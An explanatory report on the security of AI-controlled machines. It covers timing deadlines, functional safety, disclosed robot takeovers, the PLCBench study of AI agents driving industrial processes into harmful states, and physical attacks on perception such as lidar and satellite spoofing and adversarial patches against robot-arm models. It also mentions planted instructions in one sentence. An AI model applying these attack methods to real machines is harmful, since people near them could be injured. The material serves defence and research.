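# Security of Physical AI: Meeting Timing, Safety and Cybersecurity Demands Together

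## What must an AI-controlled machine get right, and by when?

Physical AI refers to learned models whose outputs move a machine, such as a car, a robot arm, a production line or an aircraft. The term is recent, and the World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world*, an opinion article of April 2026, notes that the field still has no standard name. Many researchers write "embodied AI" for much the same thing. The machine has to choose the right action and carry it out in time, even if someone is tampering with its sensors, software or network.

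Securing AI-controlled machines draws on three engineering fields. Real-time computing deals with programs that must produce results by a deadline, functional safety with control systems whose failure can hurt people, and cybersecurity with deliberate interference. These fields developed mostly separately, and each has its own vocabulary.

### The loop and the models in it

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense and control a physical process in a continuous loop. Sensors measure the process, a program computes a response, actuators (motors, brakes, valves) carry it out, and the sensors measure the result. *Timing Predictability and Security in Safety-Critical Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (Mubeen, Lisova and Vulgarakis Feljan, 2020) uses the airbag as an example: crash sensors detect a sharp deceleration, and a computing unit decides whether to inflate the bag. The paper treats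 the computing unit and its ports as the embedded system, and the sensors, the bag and the moving car as parts of the larger cyber-physical system. This boundary matters for timing because a unit can meet every deadline at its own ports and still act too late if the sensor reading took too long to reach it.

The loop also makes errors more dangerous. A wrong label on a photograph does not get worse before someone corrects it, but *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that physical dynamics can amplify an error in a moving machine before it is corrected.

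An airbag doesn't need a learned model, and early cyber-physical systems ran on hand-written rules. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) describes how those early systems developed into the systems of the 2010s and 2020s, which tightly integrate perception, decision and action. Learned models are now used at several points in the loop from perception to action.

In road transport, neural networks do most of the perceiving. *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2022) describes a typical camera-based car in which neural networks find objects, lanes and open road, a fusion step merges their outputs into positions, a planner picks a route and then a trajectory, and a controller turns the trajectory into brake, throttle and steering commands. Mubeen and colleagues use a similar running example from industrial automation, a quarry where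 driverless haulers carry stone to a crusher. A remote centre sends the haulers speed and direction commands, which they can override when their own sensors detect a hazard.

An AI model's main job can be planning. *Research Challenges for Combined Autonomy, AI, and Real-Time Assurance*, by Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues, describes a drone that films a person and plans its own flight path to get the best shot. Other models are part of the feedback control itself. At the DIII-D fusion facility in the United States, small neural networks run once per control cycle, and control logic converts their outputs into commands for particle beams, heating and gas valves.

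A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements, which covers nearly the whole path from sensing to action. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models typically join a large network that interprets the scene to a specialised part that generates the motion. Many output an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, where older designs output one command at a time. Most of them drive robot arms, but *LiteVLA-H* (2026) puts one on a drone. The model produces a guidance action in about 51 ms and a one-sentence description of the scene in about 150 ms, and the flight loop waits only for the action.

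### Deadlines and what it costs to miss one

Control software consists largely of tasks, which are pieces of a program that run repeatedly. A task is released when it becomes ready to run, and its period is the time between one release and the next. Its deadline is the latest time its result can arrive and still be used. Its worst-case execution time is the longest it can take on its processor when nothing interrupts it.

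Response time is a different quantity. It runs from release to completion and includes waiting for other tasks. If the task becomes ready at time r and finishes at time f, then

R = f − r,

and the task meets its deadline D when R ≤ D. A task with a worst-case execution time of 5 ms can easily have a response time of 40 ms if it has to queue. (Engineers calculate the largest possible R from the worst-case execution times of all the tasks that share the processor.) Jitter is the spread of the response times. Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems*, define it as the largest observed R minus the smallest.

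Engineers classify timing requirements by how much damage a missed deadline does. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) defines a hard requirement as one where every run of every task must finish within its deadline. Under a firm requirement, a late result is worthless and the system discards it, but a single miss is not disastrous. Under a soft requirement, a late result loses only some of its value.

Many control loops fit none of these well. A throttle can hold its last setting for a moment without harm, but not for long. Such a loop has a weakly-hard requirement, meaning the system stays safe if a task misses at most m deadlines in any k consecutive runs. A hard requirement is the case where m = 0 and k = 1. *Probabilistic Safe WCET Estimation for Weakly Hard Real-Time Systems at Design Stages* (2023) gives the example of a vehicle's throttle task that runs 20 times a second and tolerates three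 misses in 20 runs. If the task misses a fourth, the vehicle may arrive late or hit something.

Because of the word "any" in that definition, a good average is not enough. A throttle task that misses four deadlines in a row and then none for an hour has an excellent average but has still broken the rule, because the engine ran on an old command for about a fifth of a second. *SAW* (2020) notes that a weakly-hard limit still permits a proof that the system is safe, whereas a soft deadline does not, because it tolerates any number of misses. Someone still has to supply that proof by showing that the physical process can tolerate every permitted pattern of misses.

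### Why a neural network's running time varies

Running a trained network on a new input is called inference. The time it takes varies from image to image, even though many networks perform the same arithmetic on every image.

Part of the variation in running time comes from the scene. Liu and colleagues timed seven perception networks on the hardware of their day, and for four of them the slowest run took over 100 ms longer than the fastest. The lane detector LaneNet averaged 82 ms with a spread of 282 ms. Some detectors first propose candidate regions and then examine each one, so they take longer on a busy street, which yields more candidates. In one such detector, the time spent after the main network computation had a correlation of 0.98 with the number of detected objects. Simulated heavy rain made the detectors faster because it left them fewer candidates to process.

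The variation wastes time even when nothing goes wrong. LaneNet's worst observed run took about 340 ms, but over 95% of its runs finished in under 160 ms. A designer who treats the deadline as hard must reserve the full 340 ms for every run, and most runs leave at least about 180 ms unused.

The rest of the variation comes from the computer. Abdelzaher and colleagues explain that manufacturers optimise general-purpose platforms for average performance, with worst-case timing a lesser concern. For example, a graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of calculations in parallel, but it usually relies on an ordinary processor to detect each camera frame, hand over the work, wait for the result and pass it on. That processor generally runs Linux, which also handles logging, networking and other programs.

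Sinha and colleagues, who work at the chip maker NVIDIA, measured how this affects the slowest runs. They ran five image-classification networks 50,000 times each on a real-time version of Linux, starting every run from a reserved processor core while loading the other cores with disk and memory traffic. One network had a median time of 0.83 ms but a jitter of 98 ms, because a rare stall made a single run more than a hundred times longer than usual. No other program could use the reserved core, but it still shared memory, drivers and the operating system's kernel with the rest of the machine. When the researchers moved the whole loop onto the GPU, jitter fell to between 0.009 and 0.086 ms across the five networks. The remedy is NVIDIA's own, but the stall matters more here, and it occurred on a system that its builders had already tuned for steady timing.

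Scheduling can cause much longer delays than a single stall. In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026) ran a small plasma network at DIII-D 1,000 times a second, so each run had a deadline of 1 ms. On an idle core, a run took about a third of a millisecond. With four busy programs on the same core and ordinary scheduling, the network missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines, and the backlog pushed the median response time to 5.3 seconds. With real-time priority, which runs the network's task ahead of the others, it missed none. But priority only controls access to the core. It doesn't remove the contention in memory and drivers that stalled NVIDIA's reserved core, and the competing programs in the fusion test put little strain on memory or drivers.

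The same study shows that a GPU can be slower than an ordinary processor core. A controller processes one input at a time, so the fixed delay of handing work to the GPU can be longer than the calculation itself. For the smallest model, one ordinary core answered within 3.6 microseconds in 99% of cycles, compared with 28 microseconds for a large data-centre GPU.

Most operating systems built for guaranteed timing lack the GPU software and camera drivers that AI needs. According to Sinha and colleagues, QNX is the only commercial real-time system that supports NVIDIA's GPU platform, and it supports only a safety-certified subset. So developers mostly stay with Linux. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey, reports scheduling delays of 5 to 20 ms on one common family of the compact boards used inside robots. It also reports that a board can lose up to 60% of its cold throughput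 once it warms up and throttles itself, a loss that a one-minute test will miss.

These problems are worst for large models. Contact-rich manipulation, such as fitting parts together, needs a new command about every 33 ms. Jung and colleagues measured 117 to 396 ms per inference for four vision-language-action models on a strong desktop GPU, and 304 to 2,603 ms on an onboard computer. If a model outputs actions in chunks, the robot can carry out one chunk while the model computes the next, which hides some of the delay. But the next chunk is then based on older observations. In 43,200 simulated episodes, overlapping execution and computation raised speed by up to 3.9 times and cut task success by up to 56 percentage points, though these maximums may not come from the same model.

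Other models appear fast enough in published benchmarks. *TurboVLA* (2026) runs at 32 Hz, or about 31 ms per inference, on the same type of desktop GPU, and NVIDIA reports 27.9 ms for one of its robot models on a data-centre chip. The *TurboVLA* figure is a median over 50 runs and excludes input preparation and communication with the robot. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) cautions that NVIDIA's benchmark also sets no worst-case bound for the whole path from sensor to motor. A median cannot show whether a system meets a hard deadline, because half of all runs are slower and even the slowest must finish in time.

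### Hazards, and harm without a fault

A hazard is a potential source of harm, meaning injury or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026) quotes the standard definition of safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe machine can still carry some risk.

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Engineers analyze it by starting from a hazard and working back to its causes. For the quarry haulers, the main hazard is a collision, and Mubeen and colleagues list among its causes an object detected too late, an overloaded processor, an object placed at the wrong position, and a lost or delayed command. Three of these four concern timing. The researchers conclude that nobody can guarantee the functional safety of a time-critical machine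 without first showing that its timing is predictable.

When something fails, the machine is usually meant to reach a safe state, in which the risk of harm is acceptably low. A hauler in a quarry can normally do this by standing still, but a drone in the air has no option that easy.

A machine can also cause harm when nothing in it has failed. Zhao gives the example of a vehicle's perception system that has no hardware fault but is dangerous because its performance is limited. Engineers treat this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality", which also covers misuse that the maker could have foreseen. Learned models make such performance limits much more common. For example, a pedestrian detector trained mostly on daylight pictures may do badly at dusk even though every chip works and the program runs exactly as written, so there is no broken part to replace.

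### When someone wants the machine to fail

Security is protection against deliberate interference. Its textbook goals are confidentiality (only authorised people can read the information), integrity (nobody has altered it without permission) and availability (authorised users can get it when they need it). In a machine with deadlines, availability also requires the information to arrive on time. Abdelzaher and colleagues sort attacks on AI by the same goals. An attacker breaches confidentiality by working out whose records a model was trained on, and integrity by tampering with its inputs or training data. In 2021, the same researchers found that attacks on availability, including those that cause delays, had received little attention.

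A vulnerability is a flaw, a threat is a potential source of damage, and an attack carries out a threat by exploiting a vulnerability. A threat model states which attackers a design must withstand. In *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026) base their threat model on the point of contact, the method and the attacker's capability, which ranges from opportunists with public tools to insiders and compromised suppliers. A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model. For example, a digital signature on a sensor's messages stops an intruder on the network from inventing readings, but it doesn't stop a person from shining a laser into the sensor, which then sends the false reading with a genuine signature.

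English has separate words for safety and security, but Chinese uses *anquan* for both and German uses *Sicherheit*. Zhao, who wants Chinese engineers to adopt a second word, borrows a short distinction in which safety concerns whether the system will harm its environment, and security concerns whether the environment will harm the system. Random faults aren't timed to do the most harm, so engineers can estimate how often they will occur and how rarely two independent faults will coincide. Those estimates don't apply to an attacker, who can choose the moment and cause both faults together.

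Using one word for safety and security can hide a gap in an argument. In Zhao's example, the maker of an automated car shows that it has dealt with every hazard it identified, and an attacker then slips in a software update that changes a detection threshold. Reviewers who don't distinguish the two may check whether the list of hazards was complete but not who can sign an update. Safety and security failures can still have the same outcome. Feng and colleagues observe that a laser aimed at a car's lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light) can cause the same perceptual failure as an unlucky reflection, and either can lead to a collision.

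### A car, a pedestrian and 15 metres

A car at 50 km/h travels 13.9 metres per second. If full braking decelerates it at 8 m/s², a reasonable figure for a dry road, it needs v²/2a, or about 12.1 m, to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, the car can travel only 2.9 m before full braking begins, which takes roughly 210 ms. Within that time after light reaches the camera, the system must read out the image, run inference, plan a response, send the message to the brakes and build up brake pressure.

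| Delay before full braking | Distance covered in that time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 1.4 m | Stops 1.6 m short |
| 150 ms | 2.1 m | Stops 0.9 m short |
| 300 ms | 4.2 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 16 km/h |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h |

Suppose this car normally needs 150 ms. It can still hit the pedestrian if the detector's answer is wrong, late or forged. The detector may answer on time but mistake the pedestrian for a lamp post. It may be right, but a stall of the kind NVIDIA measured stretches the 150 ms to 250 ms or more. Or it may be right and on time, but an intruder on the car's internal network replaces its message with one that reports a clear road. The intruder could also report a pedestrian who isn't there and make the car brake hard in front of a lorry.

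Each failure has remedies, and they use time from the same 210 ms. To reduce wrong answers, a designer might require three consecutive camera frames to agree before the car brakes. At 30 frames a second, the two extra frames add 67 ms. This brings the total to 217 ms, so the car reaches the pedestrian at about 4 km/h. A smaller network or a coarser image would recover the time, but the car would miss more people who are far away or half hidden.

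Protection against forgery takes time too. Checking a signature adds work at both ends of the message, and if a genuine message fails the check, that frame is lost. Comparing the camera with a second sensor means waiting for the slower of the two, and *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* notes that better alignment between sensors often uses up more of the control cycle. Some checks are too slow for the control loop. Hatami and colleagues describe a protective relay in a power grid that works on a 4 ms cycle. They also describe a method of detecting fake recordings by their trace of mains hum, which must first collect 15 to 20 seconds of signal, so they would keep it for slower jobs such as authenticating an operator's commands.

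The additions also make the system more complex. Each one adds code to verify and another task that needs processor time, which is one reason some designs keep a small trusted controller ready to take over from the complicated one.

The 210 ms depend on the car's speed. At 30 km/h, the car would have almost 1.3 seconds for the same pedestrian at the same distance, enough for the third frame, the signature and most stalls. Driving more slowly in dense streets also means arriving later, and Abdelzaher and colleagues mention that a self-driving car would have to recalculate this trade-off continuously while driving.

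## Have attackers reached AI-controlled machines in practice?

In the pedestrian example, the intruder who forged the brake message was already on the car's network. Security researchers have gained at least that level of access to many machines, and in 2026 they took control of humanoid robots, lawnmowers and robot vacuums. Malicious attacks are much rarer, and the best-documented physical damage happened at industrial sites whose controllers ran no learned models.

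News stories about hacked robots tend to mix four grades of evidence. A disclosed vulnerability is a publicly described flaw, usually with a severity score and a list of affected versions. In a takeover by researchers, the researchers have exploited the flaw on a real machine, though under conditions they chose. In a real intrusion, an attacker enters someone else's machine without permission and for their own purposes. Physical harm means the intrusion injured someone or damaged something.

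In the best-known takeover by researchers, in 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek reached a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network while a *Wired* journalist, who had agreed to the test, drove it on a motorway. They got in through the entertainment system and sent messages on the car's internal network that cut power to the wheels. In a car park they also disabled the brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. No learned model was driving the Jeep, but many of today's robots have the same weakness, a path from a wireless feature to the parts that move.

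### The Unitree G1

The Chinese company Unitree makes the G1 humanoid robot and a separate model in the same line, the G1 EDU. On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, which describes two ways to gain full control of the G1 EDU. One starts on the robot's local network, and the other starts from Bluetooth range, as The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains. Both give an attacker control of the computer that handles the robot's movement. That computer also runs the camera and speaker, so Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) equates controlling it with controlling the whole robot.

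The Bluetooth route combined several weaknesses. The robot accepted a first setup message from any nearby device without pairing. Going further required a secret key specific to that robot, but Unitree's cloud service gave the key to anyone with a valid Unitree account because it didn't check who owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could make the robot join a Wi-Fi network he controlled, and a memory error in the setup software then let him run his own code. None of these steps involved fooling the robot's AI, which an attacker doesn't need to do if they control the computer that drives the motors.

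Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to Хакер. He also showed that a compromised G1 could infect another G1 within Bluetooth range by itself, like a computer worm. He tested this on only two robots in one room, so the test doesn't show how far an infection would spread among robots that are far apart, switched off or running different firmware (the software built into the machine).

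Unitree has closed the easiest part of the Bluetooth route. Since July 2026, its cloud service has checked that an account owns the robot before releasing the key, and Laflamme confirmed that this stops the attack he demonstrated. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. It is less clear whether Unitree has fixed the flaws in the robot's own software. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not identify a firmware version that fixed them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme hasn't checked this himself.

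UniBLEed was the second such case in under a year. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, which attacks two Unitree humanoids and two Unitree robot dogs through the Bluetooth feature that sets up their Wi-Fi. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that they, too, thought the attack could spread from robot to robot. In another 2025 project, listed in a conference programme from CCC, the German hacker association, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao reported that a flaw in the cloud service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. Of the Unitree cases here, only theirs also went through the AI, using instructions planted in what the robot's AI agent reads or hears.

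### The Vision 60 and a factory robot

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot that the American company Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. On 27 July 2026, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory on three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's mobile app. The most direct flaw is a missing login, which lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network open its administration page, watch its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. Another flaw lets a modified app join an operator's session unnoticed. The robot's messages also lack cryptographic protection, so an attacker on the local network can disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control.

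The advisory describes what an attacker could do with the three flaws, but it lists no known exploitation of any of them. It also lists no fix, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reported in December that there was still none. An earlier advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), covered one critical and two high-severity flaws in an older version.

Little research shows what would happen physically if someone took over such a robot. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, reviewed about 130 publications and classed only 15 as direct evidence from four-legged robots. Some of the danger is clear from mechanics alone. A 50 kg robot moving at 3 m/s carries 225 joules, about as much as a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 m, which is enough to injure someone badly. Sabouri writes that a communication delay of 50 ms can make a four-legged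 robot miss a step on a staircase and fall, though this must depend on how much of the balancing runs on board. According to the survey, protections for the link between operator and robot are mature and already in field use. Boston Dynamics, for example, gives each Spot robot its own cryptographic keys. The Vision 60 therefore lacked protections that other makers already had.

A researcher at the security firm Claroty found a flaw in the controller of Universal Robots' arms, which work beside people in factories. Anyone who could reach one of the controller's network services could run commands on the controller without logging in. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* notes that an attack works only if the owner has switched the service on and the attacker can reach it, which a corporate firewall normally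 prevents from outside. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaw. Universal Robots had a fix ready in version 5.25.1 of its software when the flaw became public, but owners must install the update to protect their robots.

### One flaw, thousands of machines

Some takeovers in 2026 reached far more machines than the researcher owned. Makris, one of the two people behind UniPwn, found that every Yarbo robot lawnmower had the same administrator password, so one mower gave access to every active Yarbo mower in the world. Each weighs over 200 pounds and has blades. An owner could change the password, but the next update changed it back. According to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*, Yarbo first defended the access as a deliberate design for remote support. It later fixed some flaws in its app but had not patched the most serious ones,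 in the mowers' firmware.

Robot vacuums had similar problems. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, an engineer who was using AI to build a custom remote control for a DJI vacuum, found that he could see and steer about 6,700 of them around the world. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that DJI issued updates, though some problems remained at the time. A researcher known as tokay0 found that the digital certificate from one Shark vacuum could be used to command others in the same cloud region. The researcher tested this on two vacuums bought for the purpose and saw about 674,000 others send replies linked to the command feature. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., nobody hacked those 674,000. Shark's maker fixed the problem in its cloud by 20 July, so owners did not have to install anything.

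When one secret gives access to a whole fleet, whether it leads to a researcher's takeover or a real intrusion depends mostly on who finds it. Azdoufal reported the access to DJI, which paid a reward, but someone else could have kept quiet and used it. A maker can sometimes fix this kind of flaw for every customer at once, as Shark's maker did, whereas a flaw in the robot's own software remains on each machine until its owner updates it.

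### What the robot vulnerability database counts

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports its first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November:

| Group of records | Finding | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1,134 assessed records | An attacker could exploit the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 (79.1%) |
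| 1,134 assessed records | An attacker would have to touch the hardware | 8 |
| 255 robot-specific records | An attacker needs a network connection but no login and no action by the user | 167 (65.5%) |
| 255 robot-specific records | Confirmed evidence of a fix exists | 127 (49.8%) |
| 255 robot-specific records | The flaw could seriously affect physical safety | 81 (31.8%) |

These figures count disclosed flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them, so they do not measure how often attacks occur. One record may describe a flaw in a single discontinued robot or in a product with a hundred thousand owners. The totals also depend on which robots researchers examine. A robot that a hobbyist can afford to buy and take apart will probably have more records than an expensive one with worse security.

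The 897 records come from the whole collection, so they don't show that 79% of robot flaws are open to remote attack. The closest figure for robots alone is the 65.5% of flaws that attackers can exploit without a login or a mistake by the user. That large share fits the G1 and Vision 60 cases, where the main weaknesses were wireless setup and missing logins.

Half of the robot records have a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of those for AI software. Some of the other robot flaws may have an unconfirmed fix, as the G1's do. Part of the gap may come from record-keeping. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can see when a fix goes in, while a robot maker can change its firmware without announcing what it fixed.

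The group says that the safety rating is its own judgement, and it doesn't present the 81 records as proven attacks. Some judgement is unavoidable because the base severity score in a typical advisory covers the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, but not whether the machine can injure someone. However, the security firm VicOne helped to build the database, and the group, also called Robotic Hacking Village, describes its organisers as researchers from a VicOne laboratory. VicOne sells protection, so it has a commercial interest in high ratings, and an independent rating of the same records would help.

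### Real intrusions and physical harm

Attackers have taken over household robots at least a few times. In October 2024, Australia's ABC News reported that strangers had hacked Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities in May. They shouted racist abuse through the speakers, and in one home they used the robot to chase the owner's dog. Ecovacs said the attackers got in by trying passwords stolen from other services. The owners were frightened, but nobody was physically hurt.

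None of the 2026 robot disclosures described above includes an injury or a confirmed criminal attack, but attacks may have gone undetected or unreported. Many robots keep no record that would reveal an intruder, and if a hijacked robot falls on someone, the owner may well blame a malfunction. Researchers also tend to publish what they find, while criminals and armies have strong reasons to keep it secret.

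Physical damage from cyberattacks is well documented in industry. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites Stuxnet, BlackEnergy and Triton as malware that showed how a compromised control or protection system can affect physical operations. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran by changing their speed. In December 2015, attackers who used BlackEnergy against Ukrainian power companies cut electricity to about 225,000 customers. Triton got into the protection system of a petrochemical plant. More recently, Poland's computer emergency team reported a destructive attack that hit industrial devices as well as ordinary computers.

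These cases show that an attacker can break equipment through a computer. They are weaker evidence of how often this will happen to machines with learned models. The people behind Stuxnet had to understand a particular enrichment plant in detail, and few attackers have had the time or expertise to do that.

### Does AI lower the skill an attacker needs?

Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026) report in *Cybersecurity AI* that they gave an AI security tool the product names of three consumer robots, but no technical documents. The robots were a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner. The tool looked for ways in and tested them, while a human operator guided the work and stepped in when a test threatened to affect the manufacturers' cloud systems. It found 38 vulnerabilities, 30 of which the researchers rated high or critical. A co-author, writing for the security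 consultancy IOActive (2026), concludes that the need for expertise no longer protects robots from attack.

The study didn't measure how much skill the tool replaces, because the operators were professionals and no beginners took part, with or without AI. Most of its authors work for Alias Robotics, which makes the tool. The timings are approximate and don't come from a controlled comparison. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that these discoveries would once have taken months of specialised research, but also report that an independent human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours.

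The three robots were also easy targets. All had basic authentication failures, which the researchers don't consider sophisticated. If a machine accepts commands from anyone who connects to it, an attacker needs patience to find the flaw but little skill. With AI, searching takes less effort, so an attacker can examine many more products, and that may matter more than any gain in expertise. The vacuum case fits this explanation. Azdoufal, an engineer using an AI assistant, wasn't looking for a flaw when he found one that exposed thousands of homes.

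PLCBench tests AI agents on a harder task with less human help. A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is the industrial computer that reads a plant's sensors and commands its pumps and valves. Zhou and colleagues connected four commercial controllers to simulations of four physical processes. AI agents based on five families of language models then tried to push each process into a harmful state and keep it there. The agents knew the controller's network address, the process and the goal, but had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which of its stored values mattered.

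An agent succeeded in 75 of 240 runs (31%), including at least one run on each of the 16 combinations of controller and process. Runs averaged about half an hour. In 98 runs, the agent never read valid data from the controller. In another 62, it changed a value that the process used but couldn't sustain the harmful state. Agents did better when they could see more of the process. Once they had changed a relevant value, they reached the goal 64% of the time with the fuller view and 44% without it.

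PLCBench provides stronger evidence about agents' skill than the consumer-robot study, because nobody guided the agents during a run and fixed rules, applied to independent records, decided whether they had succeeded. The researchers did give the agents general advice on method, such as changing one value at a time and then checking the response. The controllers were real but the processes were simulated, so no agent had to overcome a relief valve or an operator who noticed something odd. Each agent also began with a working connection to the controller, so PLCBench didn't test whether agents could get one, which is a large part of an attacker's job in a well-separated factory network.

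## How can an attacker make the AI see or decide wrongly?

The AI agents in PLCBench began with a connection to the controller they attacked. An attacker without one can still change what a machine senses by aiming a laser at it, sticking a pattern on a wall or holding up a printed sign. Another may tamper with the model's training data months earlier. The software then runs as written and on time, but the machine does the wrong thing.

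### From a false reading to a wrong movement

A false reading does no harm if a later stage corrects it. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) used 121 papers to trace how errors spread through the modules that most self-driving cars, ground robots and drones share. Between detection and planning, a tracking module links sightings of the same object over time, and a prediction module estimates where it will go.

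An attacker can make a car's lidar detect a vehicle that isn't there. Most self-driving cars merge lidar data with camera images, a step called sensor fusion, and images of an empty road can outweigh the false detection. But some fusion designs give the lidar more weight, and an attacker can pick an area where lidar data dominates.

Tracking absorbs brief errors because a tracker combines each new measurement with its own forecast. In a simple version,

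new estimate = forecast + K × (measurement − forecast),

where K is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose K is 0.2 and the measured position of a stationary object jumps by 1 m. After one false frame, the estimate has moved by 0.2 m. After ten, it has moved by almost 0.9 m. A tracker also bridges gaps, so a ghost that appears in most frames can become an object that seems to be there all the time.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues demonstrated a different weakness on recorded driving data. They changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle". The tracker handles each class separately, so it started a new track for the supposed motorcycle. After 0.5 s of wrong labels, it dropped the car's original track, along with the car's motion history. The new track was too short for the prediction module to use, so the system still detected an object there but had no forecast of where it was going.

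The researchers inserted the wrong labels directly into the data, so the experiment tests how the tracker reacts to them, not whether an attacker could cause them. The outcome also depends on the tracker's design, but Apollo and Autoware, two major open-source driving systems, use an object's type in tracking too.

Prediction can enlarge an error by projecting it forward in time. If false measurements make a car in the next lane appear to drift half a metre sideways in half a second, continuing that drift for three seconds gives 3 m, nearly the width of a lane. The planner may then brake for a lane change that isn't happening. Real systems have some protection against this. Apollo, for example, smooths each object's path before predicting its motion, and it uses its neural predictor only for close objects on roads without clear lane markings. In one published attack, objects placed around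 a parked car caused a prediction model to forecast that the car would move, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that Apollo would make no forecast for a parked car.

An error affects planning mainly when it concerns something close to the machine's path. A falsely detected object directly ahead forces a stop, while a misread sign or a wrong forecast causes a crash only in particular traffic situations. Researchers have also found weaknesses in planners themselves, some of which brake or detour unnecessarily when objects are in certain places.

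Monitors in the control software can block extreme commands but are less effective against small deviations. A drone has fewer stages that can catch an error. The innermost loop of the PX4 autopilot runs about 400 times a second on data from motion sensors, so a false reading of the drone's rotation can reach the motors without passing through a detector or planner. Researchers have produced such readings by playing sound at a frequency that makes the sensor vibrate, but the sound source must be close and well aimed.

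### False signals to lidar and satellite receivers

A lidar measures distance by timing the echo of a laser pulse. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay, so an echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds late places a point 15 m too far away. In lidar spoofing, the attacker fires pulses at the sensor that match the wavelength, width and timing of real echoes. Researchers have used this to make lidars detect vehicles that aren't there and to hide real objects.

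Close objects are the hardest to fake because a real one would return a dense cloud of points. According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, spoofing an object within 5 m of a modern lidar remains difficult. Some newer sensors also vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable fingerprint, but researchers have already attacked some of these. An attacker can get around the distance limit by faking an object at medium range that moves consistently over several frames. The prediction module may then forecast a collision and make the car brake hard, even though the fake object was never close to it.

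A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of satellite signals, which a spoofer can imitate. In a "carry-off" attack, the spoofer's signals at first match the real ones, then gradually overpower them and shift the calculated position without a sudden jump. Against cars, the attacker can usually control the false position only to within metres, and most cars compare it with data from motion sensors, lidar or cameras. In one published attack, the spoofer waits until the fusion step, which combines these sources, relies heavily on the satellite position. This attack has made cars leave the road in tests.

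In September 2023, OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight planners, published reports from aircraft crews who had received false satellite positions over Iraq. The crew of one business jet noticed when the autopilot began turning left and right. They nearly entered Iranian airspace without clearance and had to ask air traffic controllers for headings. The jet's inertial system, which tracks position from the aircraft's own motion and should work without satellites, had also failed. On many aircraft, the satellite receiver regularly corrects the inertial system, so a forged position can also corrupt the system that crews would check it against. No learned model was involved, but a robot that combines its sensor data in the same way can have the same problem.

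Vision-language-action models also depend on physical sensors. *Phantom Menace* (2025) covers attacks that inject laser light, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound into their cameras and microphones. It estimates the effect on the robot's actions with a framework that moves between real measurements and simulation.

### Patterns that fool a neural network

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Suppose a detector's score for "pedestrian" were a simple weighted sum of pixel values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. An attacker could change each value slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and the small effects would add up. Real networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes similarly enough for the method to work.

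An attacker can't adjust every pixel that a moving car's camera captures, so most physical attacks use a patch, a small printable area with a strong pattern. The camera captures the patch from different distances and angles and in different light, so attackers optimise the pattern's average effect over many simulated views. This makes the patch more reliable, but a fixed pattern on a distant or moving object still works in some frames and fails in others.

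A robot arm is an easier target because its camera looks at the same table throughout the task. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, cites work where small patches cut task success by up to 100%, in simulation and in physical tests. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), an arm told to put a toy duck in a bowl succeeded in 19 of 20 trials normally and in 5 of 20 under a patch attack.

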